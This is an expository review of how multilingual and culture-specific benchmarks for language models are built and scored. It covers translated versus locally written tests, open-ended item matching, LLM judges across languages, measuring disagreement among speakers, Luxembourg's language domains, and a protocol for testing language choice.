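For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), 200 annotators read 2,850 of the English MMLU questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects, and marked any that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They marked 28% of the questions, which is the figure Oh and colleagues cite. The share was 68% in the humanities and 3% in science and mathematics. Of the marked questions, 64.5% required knowledge about North America and 20.4% about Europe.

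Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each language, first on all the annotated questions and then separately on the culturally sensitive ones and the rest. They report average shifts in ranking of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the others. Their table of individual changes shows that these figures are totals over all 14 models, so the average model moved about half a place on the sensitive questions.

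Even this difference may have little to do with culture. The other questions make up 72% of the full set, so the two rankings could not differ much. The sensitive questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, so a model that is good at history will rank higher on them even if it knows little about other cultures. *Gold vs. Translation*, which tested 29 models on translated MMLU questions, found that the rankings on both kinds of question were highly stable across languages. The labels are still useful for showing how American the test is, but they don't make it less American. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they added no new local questions.

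*Gold vs. Translation* compared translated MMLU with tests that people wrote in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. It measured how similarly two tests rank models with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed. The highest value was 0.89, for exams that overlap with MMLU's curriculum. If there are no ties, the two tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order. For SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events, τ was 0.51, or about 75% of pairs.

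Strong models do well on almost any test, so some of this agreement is unsurprising. The researchers tested whether translated scores helped predict local scores after accounting for a model's size and reading ability in the language. For questions from Swedish university entrance and professional exams, translated scores explained a further 12.8% of the variation in local scores. For SwedishFacts, they made no significant difference. SwedishFacts was the only test without multiple-choice answers, which may partly explain this result.

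Hupkes and Bogoychev had native speakers of 31 languages use popular Wikipedia pages to write questions about people and things well known locally. They then compared models' scores on these questions with their scores on questions translated from English. For some languages, a model's two scores differed by as much as 22 percentage points, and the order of difficulty of the languages changed noticeably. The ranking of the models did not change. A translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but a developer who uses it to decide which language needs the most work could easily pick the wrong one.

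Machine translation adds another source of error. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that every model scored between 2% and 34% lower with machine translations than with human ones. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found no such loss on school-test questions in 43 languages. The results may differ because machine translation does less damage to questions about reasoning than to questions full of local names, or because the translation systems differed in quality.

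Questions written by people aren't necessarily local. For *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) took 3,300 questions from a quiz website for people and tested 30 open models on them in English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. They added 5,340 more questions in French alone. The models did well on history, geography and mathematics and worse on celebrities, music, films and news. All 30 correctly answered a question about the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly answered one about what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, received from a merchant.

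This is good evidence that academic tests overestimate everyday knowledge. But Katniss is an American character, so asking about her in Dutch doesn't test whether a model knows Dutch television. Because the 3,300 questions are the same in every language, they are better suited to comparing accuracy across languages. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French and 45% in Dutch, though translation could account for some of the gap. A test of local knowledge would need questions that Dutch people ask each other.

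### Four kinds of answer

A program compared the probabilities each model gave to each quiz question's four possible answers and took the highest, so the models never had to write anything. This avoids misreading a correct reply, but it can't show what a model would write without a list of options.

*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for short, open-ended texts, such as fifty words about a person from a given country having dinner, and collected 500 responses to each prompt. A program picked out the foods, books, songs and other items mentioned and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that gives each item the same identifier in every language. The researchers could then compare responses in 13 languages without translating them.

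They measured how specific the items were (Kung Pao chicken counts as more specific than stir-fry), how many different ones a model mentioned, and what share came from the country in the prompt. They also measured how far the items overlapped when the prompt changed language:

overlap = items mentioned in both languages / items mentioned in either language

If a model names 30 dishes in Korean and 30 in Japanese, and ten are the same, the overlap is 10/50, or 0.2. That is about the average for the most consistent models. Prompts in a country's own language produced more distinct items on average (26.5 compared with 23.6), but there were many exceptions.

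The responses varied little. When an English prompt concerned an American and a book, 499 of 500 responses named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A multiple-choice test can't detect this repetition, because the novel is a good answer each time.

When a program scores open writing this way, it covers only concrete things, so it misses manners, values and any dish that nobody has entered in Wikidata. Zhao and colleagues also left out Hausa and Yoruba because the open models' responses were often unrelated to the prompt. A larger share of national items isn't always better, either. If a model's German characters never ate pizza, the model would score well for German culture but give a false picture of what Germans eat.

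A *grounded* task requires the model to apply what it knows to a particular situation. In *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), this means a scenario that leaves out the most helpful clue. One question, in Chinese, is about choosing flowers in late August. The model has to work out which festival is near, recall its customs and know what different flowers symbolise. *CulturALL* has 2,610 tasks in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions.

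The best system tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, solved 44.5% of the tasks; without search, the model solved 37.9%. When Lin and colleagues translated the tasks into English, the score with search fell to 36.4%. They suggest that the original wording carries cultural context that translation loses, which fits the earlier evidence about local exam questions.

The overall score is low partly because the researchers selected for difficult tasks. They tried draft tasks on three models, and if more than one succeeded, annotators tried to make the task harder, for example by replacing a famous place with an obscure one. They later removed every task that all 15 tested setups solved. The scores are useful for comparing strong models, but they don't mean that these models fail more than half of ordinary requests, and newer models will probably do better. Four of the 15 annotators were also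 not native speakers of the language they wrote in. And because every answer is short and objective, the test doesn't measure whether a model that names the right flower could also give the advice tactfully.

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, measured how models phrase their answers. They collected 376,000 questions from 57 Reddit forums connected with seven countries and had three open models answer them. Language models then labelled whether each answer was written from the viewpoint of a community member, generalised about groups of people or used human-like cues such as empathy. They also checked whether it followed the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people expect each other to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

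Most answers took an outsider's point of view. Ministral, a French model, sounded like an insider about 11 percentage points more often than the other two models. Answers that sounded like an insider's also tended to sound more empathetic, but Pawar and colleagues warn that the same phrases, such as "I understand", may have triggered both labels.

These measures can reveal differences that an answer key would miss, but they don't establish which framing is best. A chatbot that writes "we Koreans" falsely presents itself as Korean. Grice's maxims also reflect Western habits, so an answer that is suitably indirect in one community may lose marks for being unclear. Fewer than a thousand of the roughly 1.1 million answers were in a language other than English, so the study can't show how framing changes with language.

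### Scoring mixed languages

A language identification program needs enough text in a language it covers. Students' messages to the chatbot in Curaçao and Aruba averaged about 6 to 11 words, depending on the model and topic. One popular tool, *langid.py*, has no label for Papiamentu. GlotLID covers over 1,600 languages, including Papiamentu, but it gives a single label to a whole text.

A single language label hides the switch when a text mixes languages. One student wrote in Papiamentu about becoming a teacher and perhaps a head teacher, then ended the sentence in Dutch with *beleid/onderwijs inspectie* (policy or education inspection). Bush and colleagues therefore labelled the messages with a language model and corrected the labels themselves, but many messages were still too short to tell Curaçao's spelling from Aruba's. *MixLID* (2026) labels each token in mixed text, and *DIVERS-Bench*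 (2025) tests language identification across different kinds of text, including mixed text. Researchers still need to check any such tool against a sample of their own data.

### Judges and rating scales

Researchers often assess quality and tone with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the output of other models. A judge that is reliable in English may not be reliable in other languages. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Fu and Liu tested five judges in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was worse in languages with little digital text, even for judges trained on many languages.

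An LLM judge can be poor at scoring single replies and still rank models fairly well. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a comparison of human and LLM judgments that included several Indian languages. The average kappa between humans and LLMs was 0.49 when they chose the better of two replies and 0.31 when they scored one reply at a time. Agreement was especially low in Bengali on both tasks. Yet the human and LLM rankings of the models had a Kendall's τ of 0.76, which means they agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs.

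Both results are possible because random errors tend to cancel out over many replies, while a consistent bias remains. If a judge gave every Bengali reply half a point too much, the ranking of the models in Bengali would stay the same, but the models would appear to serve Bengali better than Odia. Researchers should therefore compare a judge's scores with those of native speakers in every language they test, and check whether the scores are too high as well as whether the ranking is right.

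A judge's accuracy also varies with the question it is given. In the study by Pawar and colleagues, two people checked samples of the labels. They accepted nearly all the labels for cues such as mentions of personal history, but for labels of whether an answer was relevant, one accepted 73% and the other 51%. Most of the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the models under test. Oh and colleagues warn that this kind of judging can be circular, since a judge with the same cultural assumptions as the model it scores may mark the same mistakes as correct.

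An automated judge can rank systems much as people do and still miss that none of them is good. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes an experiment in which models recommended recipes to simulated users based on real people. Seven of those people rated a sample of the conversations, and their ranking of the models was similar to the automated judge's. But they found the recipes repetitive and shallow, with many clichés and small variations on one dish.

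Human ratings need checking too, because people from different cultures use rating scales differently. Oh and colleagues cite research in which people who valued individualism more were less likely to choose the midpoint, even on unrelated questions. Adjusting each language's ratings to the same average would remove the effect of such habits, but it would also remove any real difference in quality.

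Asking people to choose between two replies avoids much of the problem, and it gave better agreement in the comparison with Indian languages. But it shows only which reply is better, not whether either is acceptable. Testers could add a few replies with deliberate faults, such as the wrong date or an insulting form of address, and see how severely raters in each language mark them down.

### When speakers disagree

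Accurate scoring also requires a standard of what is right, and speakers often disagree about it. In an invented example, a clinic in Willemstad has an assistant that sends patients their first message. Researchers ask local people which language it should use for a patient whose file gives no preference, and 70% choose Papiamentu, 20% Dutch and 10% English.

One way to score a model is by how often it picks the majority's choice, and another is by how often it agrees with a speaker picked at random. A third is the *total variation distance*, which compares the model's choices as a whole with those of the speakers:

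distance = ½ × (difference in Papiamentu + difference in Dutch + difference in English)

Each difference is between two shares, ignoring the sign. The distance is 0 if all the shares are the same and 1 if the model and the speakers never choose the same language. For a model that always picks Papiamentu, it is ½ × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3. Here are the scores for three imaginary models:

| Papiamentu, Dutch, English | Picks the majority's choice | Agrees with a random speaker | Distance |
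|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 70% | 54% | 0 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 10% | 17% | 0.7 |

The model that always picks Papiamentu is the best of the three for the clinic, although its distance isn't zero. The model with zero distance sends Dutch to a random fifth of patients, most of whom would have preferred Papiamentu. A single reply to somebody whose preference is unknown should usually follow the majority's preference.

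There are exceptions, because some mistakes are worse than others. If nearly everyone who prefers Papiamentu can also read Dutch, but some who prefer Dutch can't read Papiamentu, Dutch may be the safer choice. The clinic could also send a short first message in both languages and ask which one the recipient prefers.

The spread matters when people use many of a model's outputs together. Suppose the clinic trains its receptionists with a hundred simulated patients. If all of them write in Papiamentu, the receptionists get no practice with the 30 or so who would write in Dutch or English. The same applies to the characters in a novel and to text for training other models. For the same reason, 499 mentions of *To Kill a Mockingbird* are a fault, even though any one would be fine.

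Speakers may also disagree because the question left something out. The people who chose Dutch may have been thinking of patients who grew up in the Netherlands. If researchers asked about those patients separately, speakers might agree almost unanimously about each group, and a model that read the patient's file could answer correctly for both. Researchers should look for such distinctions before they conclude that speakers simply differ.

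They also need to ask enough people. If they survey only 20, chance alone will make the shares differ from those of the whole community. A model that matched the community perfectly would then have an average distance of about 0.10. With 100 people, that average would be just under 0.05. Mistakes in identifying languages also distort the distance. If a program labelled 40% of Papiamentu messages as Spanish, the model that always writes Papiamentu would appear to have a distance of 0.4 instead of 0.3.

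### Three official languages in Luxembourg

Luxembourg shows why a test can't just assign one language to each country. It has three official languages, Luxembourgish, French and German, and many residents come from other countries. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) sketches how the appropriate language there varies by domain, in Fishman's sense. Luxembourgish dominates in families, though Portuguese is central in many immigrant homes. French dominates in public administration, where Luxembourgish can add a local tone and people also use German across the border.

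Luxembourg's legislation is in French, but a 1984 law also lets people use German or Luxembourgish with courts and officials, and requires officials to reply in the same language where possible. Plum and colleagues' description of French as the only language allowed in the legal domain is therefore true of legislation but not of all legal settings. So even "law" is too broad a category for a test. A model should draft a bill in French, but it should normally answer a resident's letter to the town hall in the language of the letter.

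The language of the conversation can also differ from the language of the document. A resident might ask in Luxembourgish for help with a formal letter in French. The letter should be in French and the explanation in Luxembourgish, so a test that expects one language per reply would mark a good answer wrong. If a test averaged scores over all these situations, a model that always wrote French might get a reasonable score despite using the wrong language for most homes.

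Plum and colleagues' table matching languages to domains is an illustration, not the result of a survey. To turn it into a test, researchers would have to survey people in Luxembourg, including those who speak Portuguese at home.

### Who decides, and at what cost

The situations researchers choose limit what a test can find. Oh and colleagues argue that the field treats English as a universal baseline, so researchers working on other languages often have to show that a problem exists in English before anyone takes it seriously. Their example is working out two people's relationship from a Korean conversation, which is difficult because Koreans often omit the subject and use terms of address with particular social meanings. An English version of the task would lose most of what makes it interesting.

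They recommend that members of a community help define the tasks and standards as well as label the answers. But participation doesn't guarantee that a test represents the whole community. If all the Egyptian participants come from Cairo, they may overlook the same things about Upper Egypt that outsiders would.

All this takes time and money. *Gold vs. Translation* collected 1,500 professional judgments to check the labels on 500 questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev used separate people to write, review and answer their 15,500 questions. Small language communities, which are often the ones existing tests serve worst, can rarely afford this.

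A test of language choice can be much cheaper. If 50 people each spent a minute on each of 40 situations, they would take about 33 hours in total. This would cost £300 at £9 an hour, the rate paid to participants in the survey that MBZUAI describes. Finding the right people and writing realistic situations would probably cost more.

A more serious objection is that scores from different local tests aren't comparable. If a model scores 60% on Korean questions written by Koreans and 50% on Greek questions written by Greeks, the lower score may be due to weaker knowledge of Greece or to harder questions. Statistical methods such as the Rasch model can put both scores on one scale only if the tests share questions that are equally difficult in both languages, and many questions change in difficulty when translated.

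The objection holds for comparisons between languages, but often people need to choose a model for one language, and they can do that directly with a local test. To compare languages, researchers can use the same situations in every language and let speakers supply the answers, as *BLEnD* does with its templates. They can also compare the model with people. If Koreans agree with each other 90% of the time and Greeks 60%, a model that agrees with both groups 60% of the time is doing badly in Korean and about as well as a typical speaker in Greek.

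### A short protocol

The clinic's message can serve as an example of how to build such a test.

1. Fix the situation. Say who is writing to whom, where, why and through what medium. "A patient in Curaçao" is too vague. "A clinic's first text message to a 60-year-old patient about a routine appointment" is specific enough for people to imagine.

2. Collect speakers' choices before testing any model. Ask people of different ages, neighbourhoods and backgrounds what they would choose, why, and which other choices they would accept. Keep the full distribution of answers as well as the most common one.

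3. Vary one cue at a time. The cue might be the patient's age, the topic or the language of an earlier message. In the study by Bush and colleagues, for example, half the students should have discussed food first, to separate the effect of the topic from that of the order. Changing four two-way cues one by one takes five versions of a situation, including the original, while testing every combination takes 16. The shorter design can't show how cues interact, such as when a family topic comes up in an office.

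4. Write several paraphrases of every version, to meet Khan and colleagues' objection about wording. Native speakers should write the paraphrases in each language, and a cue should count as having an effect only if the change is larger than rewording would produce.

5. Report ability and default separately, since a wrong default is easier to fix than a missing ability. First see which language the model chooses without being told, then name the language and have speakers judge the result. Counting the sentences in the right language, as *OLA* did, isn't enough to show that they are well written. In the pilot for *MAKIEVAL*, Qwen answered up to 80% of prompts in Chinese whatever their language, but an added line naming the language solved the problem.
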